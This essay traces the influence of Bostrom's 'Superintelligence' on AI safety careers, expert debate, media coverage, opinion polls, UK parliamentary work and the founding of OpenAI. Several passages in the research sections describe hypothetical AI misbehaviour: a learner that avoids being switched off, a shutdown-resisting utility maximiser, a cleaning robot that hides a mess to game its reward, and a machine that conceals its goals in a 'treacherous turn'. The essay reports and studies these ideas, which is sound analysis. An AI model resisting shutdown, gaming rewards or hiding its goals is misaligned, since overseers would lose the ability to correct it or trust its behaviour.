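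Replies from people who already knew machine learning offer a little more evidence. A newcomer to the field asked members of an AI safety course's online chat group what had first convinced them. Three people with that background replied, and all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. But another person who had received the question later pointed out that he hadn't mentioned the book.

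Three replies can't represent a profession, and larger collections of such stories are also unrepresentative because they come from people who joined the field and stayed. A graduate student who read the book, thought it was silly and avoided the subject for ten years wouldn't appear in a survey of safety researchers. People may also remember a famous book more easily than a conversation in a corridor. Even someone who accurately remembers that the book changed his mind can't know what he would have read instead. It might have been Urban's essays in 2015, or Tegmark's *Life 3.0* by 2017.

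### How AI researchers reacted

Whether a student could act on the argument depended partly on what professors thought of it. The most important supporter was Russell, who had reached his own view before the book came out. In an online discussion at Edge.org in November 2014, he put the problem in terms that his colleagues used every day. If a machine optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, even if it is neither conscious nor hostile. For example, if a driverless car's only objective is to arrive as soon as possible, that objective leaves out the comfort of its passengers and the safety of pedestrians.

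Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, thought the danger was too far away for anyone to work on usefully, which was the point of his 2015 remark about overpopulation on Mars. He didn't dispute the mathematics, but he thought talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs AI might eliminate.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to show that most experts agreed with Ng. In 2016 he asked 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers when they thought superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, two-thirds said it would take more than 25 years and a quarter said it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that experts didn't see superintelligence as a threat.

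Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review that Oren Etzioni had asked researchers when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right that someone who answered "more than 25 years" might agree with Bostrom completely, since respondents to Bostrom's own poll had given even human-level AI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The exchange is also a sign of how much the subject's standing had changed. Gary Marcus's editor had once warned him that writing about AI risk would harm his reputation, and now two well-known AI researchers were publicly arguing about Bostrom's definition.

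DeepMind was interested from the start, and Bostrom gave a talk there on 22 September 2014, less than three months after publication, according to the University of Oxford. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute published a paper on a technical version of one of the book's worries. A machine that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being interrupted, because it gets no reward while it is switched off. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to change some learning methods to prevent this. But DeepMind's founders were worried about AI before 2014 and Armstrong already worked for Bostrom, so the institute influenced the paper more than the book did.

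Most of the profession changed more slowly. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and a strong majority wanted AI safety research to have priority. This may not reflect Bostrom's influence, because "AI safety" can also mean stopping a driverless car from hitting a cyclist. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts still knew little about the field's basic concepts, although *Superintelligence*, a bestseller, had explained several of them more than ten years earlier.

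Superintelligence may have struggled to persuade machine-learning researchers partly because it was a work of philosophy. In 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about their views on risk. According to the 2025 survey, Gates concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophy. As an Oxford philosopher, Bostrom was badly placed to persuade engineers, though he could persuade donors and students.

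### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, did more than any other paper to reach the engineers. Its main example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, since its reward depends on not seeing any mess. It might also need human feedback more often than anyone has time to give it, try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits it learned in an office into a factory where they are dangerous. The paper gives each failure a technical name and suggests experiments that a graduate student could begin at once.

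"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws on the ideas in Bostrom's book. A cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it is an example of what the paper calls reward hacking, which is close to what Bostrom calls a perverse instantiation. Scalable oversight, the problem of giving a machine enough feedback, becomes much more serious if the machine is cleverer than the person checking it. But people who worked on robotics and statistics already knew about the danger of letting a robot experiment with its mop and the trouble with moving it to a factory.

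Amodei and his coauthors cite *Superintelligence* as an example of the focus on extreme scenarios that they wanted to avoid. They argue that people can discuss accidents usefully without such scenarios, and that relying on them can make the discussion vague and speculative. The book therefore influenced the paper partly as something they wanted to distance themselves from. It had made the subject well known, but in a form that many of their colleagues disliked.

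"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could probably have been written in a similar form without Superintelligence. Christiano, one of its six authors, had been in the field for years, and engineers kept running into reward hacking in real systems. But without the publicity after 2014, the authors' employers might have been slower to see the point of the work, and fewer students might have been looking for such a list of research problems.

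### Garfinkel's objection

By 2020 many people had changed careers because of the danger Bostrom described, but Ben Garfinkel thought too few had checked the argument first. In a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays were almost the only detailed accounts of how an AI accident could end humanity, and that hardly any sceptical experts had gone through them point by point. He found newer arguments more plausible, but some existed only as a couple of blog posts, and he wouldn't have felt comfortable telling people to change careers because of those.

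Garfinkel had several objections to the book's reasoning. Bostrom often imagines one system suddenly becoming far more capable than everything around it. Garfinkel thought AI was more likely to improve gradually across many tasks, in which case people would see small failures before large ones and could start to fix them. He admitted that a warning isn't always enough, as climate change shows, but thought it was much better than waking up one morning to find the climate completely different.

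He also doubted that giving a machine the right goals would be so hard. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face, yet engineers had trained machines to do it from examples. They might teach machines human preferences in the same way.

Garfinkel's cleverest objection is to the idea that most possible goals would make a powerful machine dangerous. He argued that people should ask what sort of goals the process of building AI tends to produce, not just what fraction of all possible goals are harmful. If an aeroplane has 100 windows and each can be open or closed, there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and only one has every window closed. It would be absurd to conclude that planes will fly with their windows open, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Goertzel had made a similar point in 2015, but it had far less effect on the people choosing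 careers.

Garfinkel's argument shows that dangerous goals aren't inevitable, but not that training will reliably avoid them. Engineers can see an open window, but a machine planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would hide its goals from them.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, the online discussion that followed, the researcher Wei Dai said that he and others on LessWrong had noticed many of these problems years earlier. Garfinkel agreed and named Robin Hanson and Katja Grace as other early critics, but he still thought that "something went wrong, epistemically". He remembered people seriously wondering around 2017 whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long to be useful, and he thought the community should have put more effort into criticising the arguments soon after the book came out.

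Another participant remembered those years differently. By the summer of 2017, he had heard people say that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model", and he couldn't recall anyone seriously worrying about running out of time for a doctorate. He did remember people studying short, cryptic remarks supposedly heard from an authority, when they would have been better off taking an online course in machine learning. Shah said his memories were closer to Garfinkel's.

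Garfinkel himself gave the reply that matters most for judging the book. He was less confident that the community had given AI too much money or talent, because so few people worked on it in 2017. A weak argument can justify hiring the fiftieth person to work on a serious danger, even if it couldn't justify hiring the fifty-thousandth. He still recommended AI safety as a career and wanted the field to grow. So even if he is right about the book's mistakes, it may have led people to useful work for partly bad reasons.

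### Whether they worked on the right problems

The recruits' usefulness also depended on what they worked on. According to Burden, early researchers usually imagined an advanced AI as an agent that gives every outcome a numerical value, or utility, and picks the action with the highest expected value. They studied, among other problems, how to make such a machine accept being switched off. If it values being switched off less than carrying on, it will resist. If it values being switched off more, it will try to make someone switch it off. If the two values are equal, it has a reason to take wild risks and shut itself down unless they turn out well.

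This was an elegant problem, but language models developed differently. Engineers first train them to predict text, and nobody writes down a utility function for them. They also turned out to be good at interpreting vague requests, roughly as Garfinkel had expected. This makes some of Bostrom's examples look dated, such as the AI that paralyses people's faces when asked to make them smile.

Bostrom had partly anticipated this, writing in the book that a machine may understand that its designers meant something else and still not care. Understanding an instruction is separate from trying to follow it, and understanding is much easier to test. The older work became more relevant when companies began to train language models with rewards and let them carry out long tasks by themselves, because the models then behaved more like the agents in the book.

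The results were mixed. MIRI, whose mathematical approach was closest to the book, announced in 2020 that its main research programme since 2017 had made too little progress, and it later turned mostly to public communication and policy. The researchers who had chosen machine learning did better. Scalable oversight became a central problem for companies building chatbots, and methods for training a system from people's judgements of its behaviour turned out to work on language models. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, researchers were asked to compare five ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe. The scenario called "Superintelligence", in which a single hostile system quickly becomes extremely powerful, was by then only one of them.

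This suggests that the book did more to get people working on AI safety than to help them decide what to work on. Someone who entered the field in 2016 with a mistaken picture of future AI could correct it by 2020 and would also have several years of experience by then. Someone who first became worried in 2022 would have started with a more accurate picture but no experience.

Not all of that experience went into safety. Amodei led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before leaving to co-found Anthropic, another company that builds advanced AI. There is no good evidence that the book recruited him, but his career shows how easily someone could move between making AI safer and making it more powerful. Open Philanthropy's survey didn't clearly separate the two either. Open Philanthropy reported that OpenAI's employees tended to say working there had increased the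 good they could do, and it gave their answers extra weight because it expected so much of them. If some of them mainly helped to make AI more powerful, the survey may have counted harm as a success.

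## Public and political concern

The University of Oxford claims in its REF submission that the book "sparked a worldwide debate about the dangers of unsafe AI". Such a debate could matter even if it led no one to become a researcher, because worried voters may push governments to regulate AI companies. The claim is also easier to check than a story about how the book changed someone's career, because researchers have counted newspaper articles, pollsters have asked the same questions years apart, and Parliament publishes what witnesses tell its committees.

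### Newspapers

The longest record of press coverage comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to read each one and mark the hopes and fears in it.

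The share of articles about AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, nearly five years before *Superintelligence* came out. Fast and Horvitz couldn't identify the cause but note that the rise followed advances in deep learning and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting of AI researchers. Horvitz had chaired that meeting, so he may have been more inclined than most people to think it was important.

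Fear of losing control of AI also grew. In the most recent years of the study, the share of AI articles that mentioned it was more than triple the share in the 1980s. But it is hard to say whether the rise came before or after July 2014. Readers marked this fear only 231 times in thirty years, fewer than eight times a year on average, so a few extra articles could look like a surge. Some of those marks are probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph even if only one of its three readers saw this fear in it.

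Fast and Horvitz's examples suggest that the New York Times was already covering fears about AI, and that famous people later gave reporters more reason to write about them. In a 2009 article, computer scientists debate whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. A 2015 article explains why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worry. Hawking had voiced his concerns publicly before the book came out, but Musk had recommended it to his followers, so some of Bostrom's argument may have reached newspaper readers through him. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, so it wasn't limited to one newspaper. Even so, optimistic articles in the Times outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

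Media coverage of AI changed much more visibly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports a massive increase in coverage, including in outlets that had barely mentioned AI before, and a shift towards a more cautious and even alarmist tone. The analysis can't prove that ChatGPT caused these changes, but no other event that month is a plausible cause. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a separate study of headlines, which also found that coverage increased and became more negative after the launch.

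Most of this new worry wasn't about superintelligence. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted articles in the Swedish press by the kind of risk they discussed. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk, though one accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Press coverage of superintelligence therefore grew after 2022 partly because coverage of AI in general did.

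### Opinion polls

The most useful polls come from Monmouth University, which asked Americans the same questions in 2015 and 2023. In the spring of 2015, nine months after the book came out, 44% of adults were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines might eventually threaten humanity's existence. But only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 30% had never heard the term.

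College graduates, the people most likely to have read the book, were the least worried, at 28%, compared with 54% of people who had gone no further than high school. Worry differed little between people who had heard a lot about AI (44%) and those who had heard nothing (47%). If Bostrom's argument had been spreading widely by then, one would expect the well informed to be more worried than everyone else.

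Many of the others had probably got the idea from films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*. In another survey it cites, 58% of people got information about AI from films, television and social media.

Monmouth's pollsters repeated the question in late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. The Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) reports that 55% were now worried, a rise of 11 points. The margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, so the margin for the difference is roughly

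√(3.1² + 5.7²) ≈ 6.5 points.

The true rise was therefore probably between 4.5 and 17.5 points. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but Monmouth has no figure from before July 2014 and none between 2015 and 2023, so its polls can't show whether Bostrom's book, AlphaGo or ChatGPT caused it.

A 2019 poll only partly fills the gap. *Poll of 1,004 U.S. voters* (Scherlund, 2019) cites a survey by pollster Scott Rasmussen and HarrisX in which 57% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to the human race. This might mean that most of the increase came before ChatGPT. But the 57% included everyone who thought AI was at least "somewhat of a threat", while the other 43% said it wasn't one, according to Hot Air's *Poll* (2019). People may also find it easier to call something a threat than to say they personally worry about it.

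Polls from 2023 show how much a question's wording matters. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, and that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. After a public letter in March called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, Reuters asked a vaguer question and found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, according to HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*.

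| Date | People asked, all in the US | Question | Worried or saw a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2015 | 1,005 adults | How worried are you that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race"? | 44% |
| April 2019 | 1,004 registered voters | Is AI a threat to the human race? | 57% |
| January 2023 | 805 adults | Same as in 2015 | 55% |
| 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% |
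| 2023 | 4,415 adults | Does AI pose risks to humanity? | 61% |

The three results from 2023 span 15 points, more than the rise between Monmouth's two polls. Comparing Monmouth's 2015 figure with YouGov's 2023 figure would suggest that almost nothing had changed.

Monmouth found almost no change on broader questions between 2015 and 2023. Answers about jobs and quality of life moved by no more than two points, and the share of Americans who expected AI to do society more harm than good went from 42% to 41%. When the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked the same question about harm and good in 1987, 39% expected more harm. The public was therefore pessimistic about AI decades before Bostrom's book and barely more so after it, although the share expecting more good than harm fell from 20% in 1987 to 11% in 2015.

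Worry about extinction also grew least among the people who had started paying attention to AI. Between 2015 and 2023, the share of adults under 35 who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% to 45%, but the share who were worried about extinction rose only from 42% to 46%. Among people aged 55 and over, the worried share rose from 49% to 61%. The samples for these age groups are small, so the figures are rough.

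The book could hardly have moved such polls directly. The United States has about 260 million adults. If all 250,000 copies sold by 2020 had gone to Americans, and each had alarmed one person who wasn't worried before, the national figure would have risen by a tenth of a percentage point. A rise of 11 points is nearly 30 million people. Bostrom could have reached that many only through others, such as Musk and Tim Urban, and much of what they passed on was simpler than his argument.

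### The recommendations in Parliament

There are few legislators, so a book could change politics by persuading some of them even if the public never noticed it. Oxford's submission contains evidence of this from Parliament, but most of that evidence is about Bostrom's institute and subjects other than superintelligence.

Bostrom was already advising legislators when the book came out. The Digital Skills Committee's *Oral evidence transcript* (2015) lists him as a witness on 22 July 2014, nineteen days after publication. The committee presumably invited him because of his job, since it identified him as the director of an Oxford programme on future technology.

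Oxford's most important example is a 2016 recommendation by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Britain set up a standing commission on AI. The university says that testimony by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, informed the recommendation. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) shows that he did discuss the book's subject. He told MPs that the average expert gave AI an even chance of reaching human level in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050. He advised them not to legislate for that yet, but to write rules that would still work if AI became much more powerful.

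The MPs had already heard of the danger. The committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened the hearing with Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", and later brought up the article by Hawking and his colleagues. Another member asked whether people feared they were creating something they couldn't control. Bostrom may have influenced Musk's remark, but the article came out before *Superintelligence*.

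The commission was meant for other problems. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes Hawking's warning in its introduction, but it singles out bias, accountability, privacy, safety, checking that systems work as intended, and explaining their decisions. The task closest to Bostrom's concerns was advising on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress, which the MPs also wanted the commission to do. When they published the report, their interim chair, Tania Mathias, stressed that AI still had only "narrow and specific roles", according to Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

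In a joint submission with the Cambridge centre and two other groups, Cotton-Barratt's institute suggested a commission modelled on the inquiry into IVF that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the 1980s. But Nesta, an innovation charity, had already proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, a month before the MPs began their inquiry. At the hearing, the computer scientist Nick Jennings praised Warnock's commission before Cotton-Barratt spoke. The MPs would probably have recommended something similar without Bostrom's institute or his book.

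Bostrom gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 10 October 2017. The committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* shows that he shared the session with two computer scientists, Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. Wooldridge was also at Oxford, whose computer science department has described the session in an account of its own impact. Two departments could therefore claim some credit for the same evidence, but neither claim would establish which witness changed a peer's mind.

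The philosophy department credits Bostrom's testimony and his institute's written evidence with two of the committee's recommendations. The first was to increase funding for doctorates in AI and machine learning. The second was to have applicants for research grants show that they understood how others might misuse their work. More doctorates could produce more safety researchers, but most of the students would probably work on making AI more powerful. Bostrom's own principle was to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so the first recommendation could have done harm by his standard. The second is closer to his institute's later work on criminals and hostile governments than to Superintelligence, which is about machines that nobody can control.

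In the summary of their report, quoted in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), the peers say that they discussed superintelligent machines, the subject of Bostrom's book, but think AI's real risks are "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), Martin Rees, who had praised the book in 2014, called the report "timely and balanced" and said that AI was still at the "baby stage".

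Oxford's third example is even weaker. An all-party group of MPs and peers quoted Allan Dafoe, a researcher at the institute, when it recommended studying how other countries dealt with AI. The university leaves out a more relevant meeting, which Rees chaired on 19 July 2017. According to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Bostrom and three other experts discussed how to make AI safe for humans. Such meetings may have made a few politicians familiar with the subject, but that is much less than changing policy.

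### The 2023 extinction statement

Governments took up the risk of human extinction from AI in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in a speech announcing an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems. He also warned that people might lose control of a "super intelligence". The United States announced its own institute within days.

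This is much closer to Bostrom's subject than anything the parliamentary committees had recommended, but it came nine years after his book and less than a year after ChatGPT. One signatory, Yoshua Bengio, had read the argument for an intelligence explosion in 2014 or soon after and raised doubts about it. He later said that ChatGPT had changed his mind.

The book may still have sped up the response. By 2023, organisations were ready to write such a statement, and governments could hire researchers to test AI systems. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, and the book probably led it to spend some of its money sooner. Without the book, Sunak might have had fewer experts to call on, but ChatGPT would still have been released and scientists would still have been alarmed.

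MIRI has a more direct link to later regulation. MIRI (2025) reports that its governance team took part in the working groups for a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and tried to make the rules cover AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. MIRI had been warning about such systems for years before Bostrom's book.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the same danger that is far less tentative than Bostrom's. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, every person on Earth will die.

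The difference in tone was partly deliberate. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, some people think moderate warnings keep academics, companies and governments listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might respond to a plain statement of the danger. Bostrom's book had done well with donors and academics by being moderate, but Yudkowsky and Soares were trying to start a political movement.

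Their book sold well at first. It reached number 7 on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 on the hardcover list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, an online discussion. These rankings only compare it with other books that week, and one participant wondered what they meant, since the book had few Amazon reviews. MIRI reports the rankings but no total sales. By March 2026 the book had editions in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian, and The New Yorker and The Guardian had named it one of the best books of 2025.

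Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book had endorsements from Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and public figures as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Tim Urban, who had done much to popularise Bostrom's argument, thought it might be "the most important book of our time". But some who shared its concern were disappointed. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticises it for lacking the clear explanation of modern AI and its dangers that the reviewer had hoped for.

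MIRI thinks the book had an effect but cites little data to show it, and no polls from before and after publication. Its staff say that strangers seem more aware of the danger, that talks with policymakers have become more productive, and that members of Congress told them the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. They wrote this in a fundraising appeal, though they admitted that it was too early to judge the book's impact confidently. The appeal raised just over $1.8 million and secured $1.6 million in matching money, well short of its $6 million target.

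*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also had advantages that Bostrom's book lacked. Its readers had been using chatbots for almost three years, and according to MIRI, its authors' interviews and other appearances drew millions of views. The publisher's description on Apple Books begins with the 2023 extinction statement, so it appealed to a worry that many buyers already had. If even this campaign produced no clear, measured change in public opinion, Bostrom's dense philosophy book is unlikely to have produced a large one in 2014.

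Its influence on politicians is easier to trace. MIRI (2026) reports that Brad Sherman, a member of the US House of Representatives, held up a copy at a congressional hearing that January. In late February he referred to the book when he announced that he was pushing for legislation to keep AI controllable. Yudkowsky and Soares also helped brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. Sherman's announcement connects a book to proposed legislation more directly than anything in Oxford's submission does. But he may have been worried about AI before he read the book, and may have cited it to support something he already wanted to do.

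## The founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended *Superintelligence* within eight months of its publication, and in December 2015 they launched OpenAI together. People who blame the book for the AI race often rely on that sequence, but the two men may have recommended the book because they already agreed with it. Musk had been worrying about AI for about two years before it came out. The book's influence on Altman, who proposed the laboratory to Musk, is harder to judge. The founders' thinking is unusually easy to follow because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, and the case made many of their private emails public.

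### DeepMind and its first investors

OpenAI's founders wanted to compete with DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, started with two colleagues in 2010. DeepMind's founders meant to build AGI, and hardly any investors were interested. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how they won over Peter Thiel, who had made a fortune from PayPal and Facebook and was already paying for Yudkowsky's work. One of Hassabis's colleagues knew Yudkowsky, who got them speaking slots at a conference he had created. That got them into a party at Thiel's San Francisco house, where Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so instead of asking for money he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited the three men back the next day, and he and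 his firm soon invested £1.4 million.

Thiel's firm had also invested in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and in 2012 Musk met Hassabis at a conference the firm organised. Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory, where Musk told him over lunch that a colony on Mars would give people somewhere to escape to if things went badly on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow them there. According to the New York Times, Musk hadn't thought of that and was speechless. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind shortly afterwards to keep an eye on it, according to *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI (Hao, 2025).

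Musk's lawyer later told jurors that Musk had worried since college about computers becoming smarter than people, according to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’*, a report on the trial. That is hard to reconcile with the canteen story, in which his concern began later. But in both accounts he was worried well before July 2014, so the book can't have been the source.

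By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Hassabis and his fellow founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI it built. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, and Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for $650 million. The founders had asked for independent oversight of AGI before Bostrom's book came out, which shows that people in the industry could reach that idea without it.

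Musk made a profit on the sale of DeepMind but lost what influence he had. The promised board met once, on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to his office at SpaceX. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, attended with Musk and three senior Google executives. One of DeepMind's founders warned them about disinformation and job losses, and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the worries were overblown. The New York Times attributes Musk's decision to build his own laboratory partly to anger at losing DeepMind.

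### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk himself prefers a simpler explanation. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports him saying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, the Google co-founder and then a close friend, called him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page thought that would be fine as long as the AI survived. Page called him a speciesist when he said this was insane.

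Writers disagree about when the quarrel happened. Hao puts it at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in 2013, and Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk gives the same year. The New York Times, which interviewed two of the guests, puts it beside a firepit on the first night of Musk's 44th birthday party, held in Napa in July 2015.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Hassabis tells Musk that AI could follow people to Mars |
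| Mid-2013 | Musk and Page quarrel, according to Hao |
| Early 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| **July 2014** | ***Superintelligence* comes out** |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends the book |
| February 2015 | Altman recommends the book |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman suggests an AI laboratory to Musk |
| 24 June 2015 | Musk agrees to Altman's plan for it |
| July 2015 | Musk and Page quarrel, according to the New York Times |
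| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announces itself |

The year of the quarrel affects how we judge the book's influence. If Musk was already defending humanity against Page in 2013, he held the view that led to OpenAI a year before the book was published. If the quarrel took place in July 2015, he had recommended the book eleven months earlier and may have drawn on some of Bostrom's reasoning.

But the later date creates a problem for Musk's story. On 24 June 2015 Altman sent him a plan for the laboratory, covering its mission, first staff and who would govern it, and Musk replied, "Agree on all". An argument in July can't have caused him to agree, though it might have made him more determined or more generous. The earlier date fits the emails, but it would mean that Musk waited about two years after the insult before acting, and did so only when Altman made a proposal.

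The two men most likely argued about this more than once. Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he used to stay at Page's house and talk to him about AI safety late into the night. Page could easily have used the same word at two parties, and Musk could have merged the two occasions in his memory. Somebody may also have got the year wrong. Without an email or diary entry from the time, there is no way to be sure.

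Musk warned about AI much more publicly after the book appeared. He recommended it, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity, and gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015. He also claims to have met President Obama that year to explain his fears. Hao reports that Musk talked to publishers in New York about writing his own book on threats of human extinction. When Timnit Gebru, then a young researcher, asked him after a talk at Stanford why he worried about AI rather than climate change, he said that climate change was bad but wouldn't kill everyone.

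Hao attributes this burst of activity to the quarrel with Page. That explanation works only if the quarrel took place in 2013, as Hao says. If it took place in 2015, as the New York Times reports, something else must have prompted Musk to act in the second half of 2014. The book is an obvious candidate, as is the sale of DeepMind earlier that year.

### Altman's proposal

Altman was running Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups and advises their founders. In February 2014, five months before the book came out, he wrote a blog post presenting AI mainly as a promising technology that people underrated. A year later he wrote about it as a danger.

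In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, posted in February 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. A machine needn't be evil to wipe people out, he wrote, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using, and some would be easier to achieve without people. He compared this to hand-washing, which kills bacteria without any ill will towards them. He called Bostrom's "excellent book" the best thing he had seen on the topic.

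Bostrom makes the same argument about resources, so the book very probably shaped how Altman explained the danger, but it is harder to tell whether it convinced him. Some of the post comes from elsewhere. He remembered from his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often achieve their objectives in ways nobody predicted. He also suggested that intelligent machines might explain why astronomers have found no sign of aliens. He had planned to write only the second part, on what to do about the threat, but added the first because people who read his drafts persuaded him that he needed to explain why anyone should be afraid. By the time he recommended the book, he was already convinced and was looking for a way to convince others.

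Altman emailed Musk on 25 May 2015 that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

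This is close to the second premise of the argument that the book did harm, which is that anyone who fears the leading project has a reason to build AI first. But Altman doesn't argue in the email that the first project could dominate the world. Many people in Silicon Valley wanted to beat Google without accepting Bostrom's theory, and he could have been one of them. The email shows Altman acting on the logic that critics blame the book for spreading, but it doesn't show where he got that logic.

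The plan Altman sent in June was more ambitious. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises it among the trial exhibits. The laboratory would begin with seven to ten people and aim to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy. Three of the five had publicly endorsed Bostrom's book, but they were also famous technology executives whom Altman might have approached about any large project.

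In the same email, Altman mentioned a letter calling for AI regulation and advised waiting to publish it until the laboratory was under way. So he was considering at least two responses to the danger that summer, regulating AI and building it, and he chose to start building first. Nothing in Bostrom's book required that order. Bostrom wanted rival projects to work together, but Altman's plan would create another rival.

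Musk came to doubt Altman's sincerity and, Hao writes, accused him in his lawsuit of repeating Musk's own views on AI back to him to win his trust. If that were true, the book might have mattered without convincing Altman, because it gave him a respectable way to talk about Musk's fear of AI. But Altman could have learned to do that from Musk's public statements alone. The simplest reading is that Altman meant what he said, since he had publicly expressed the same fear three months before he asked Musk for help, in a post that made him look eccentric to some of the people he did business with.

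### Brockman and Sutskever

In the summer of 2015, Altman invited Musk and several researchers to dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was among the guests. OpenAI grew out of that dinner, and two of its other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, did much of the work of setting up the organization.

Brockman, a programmer, drafted the announcement that autumn. He told Musk in November that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and to "shift the dialog towards being about humanity winning" rather than any one company winning. He added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. His idealism and his recruiting strategy both gave him reason to take this position, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

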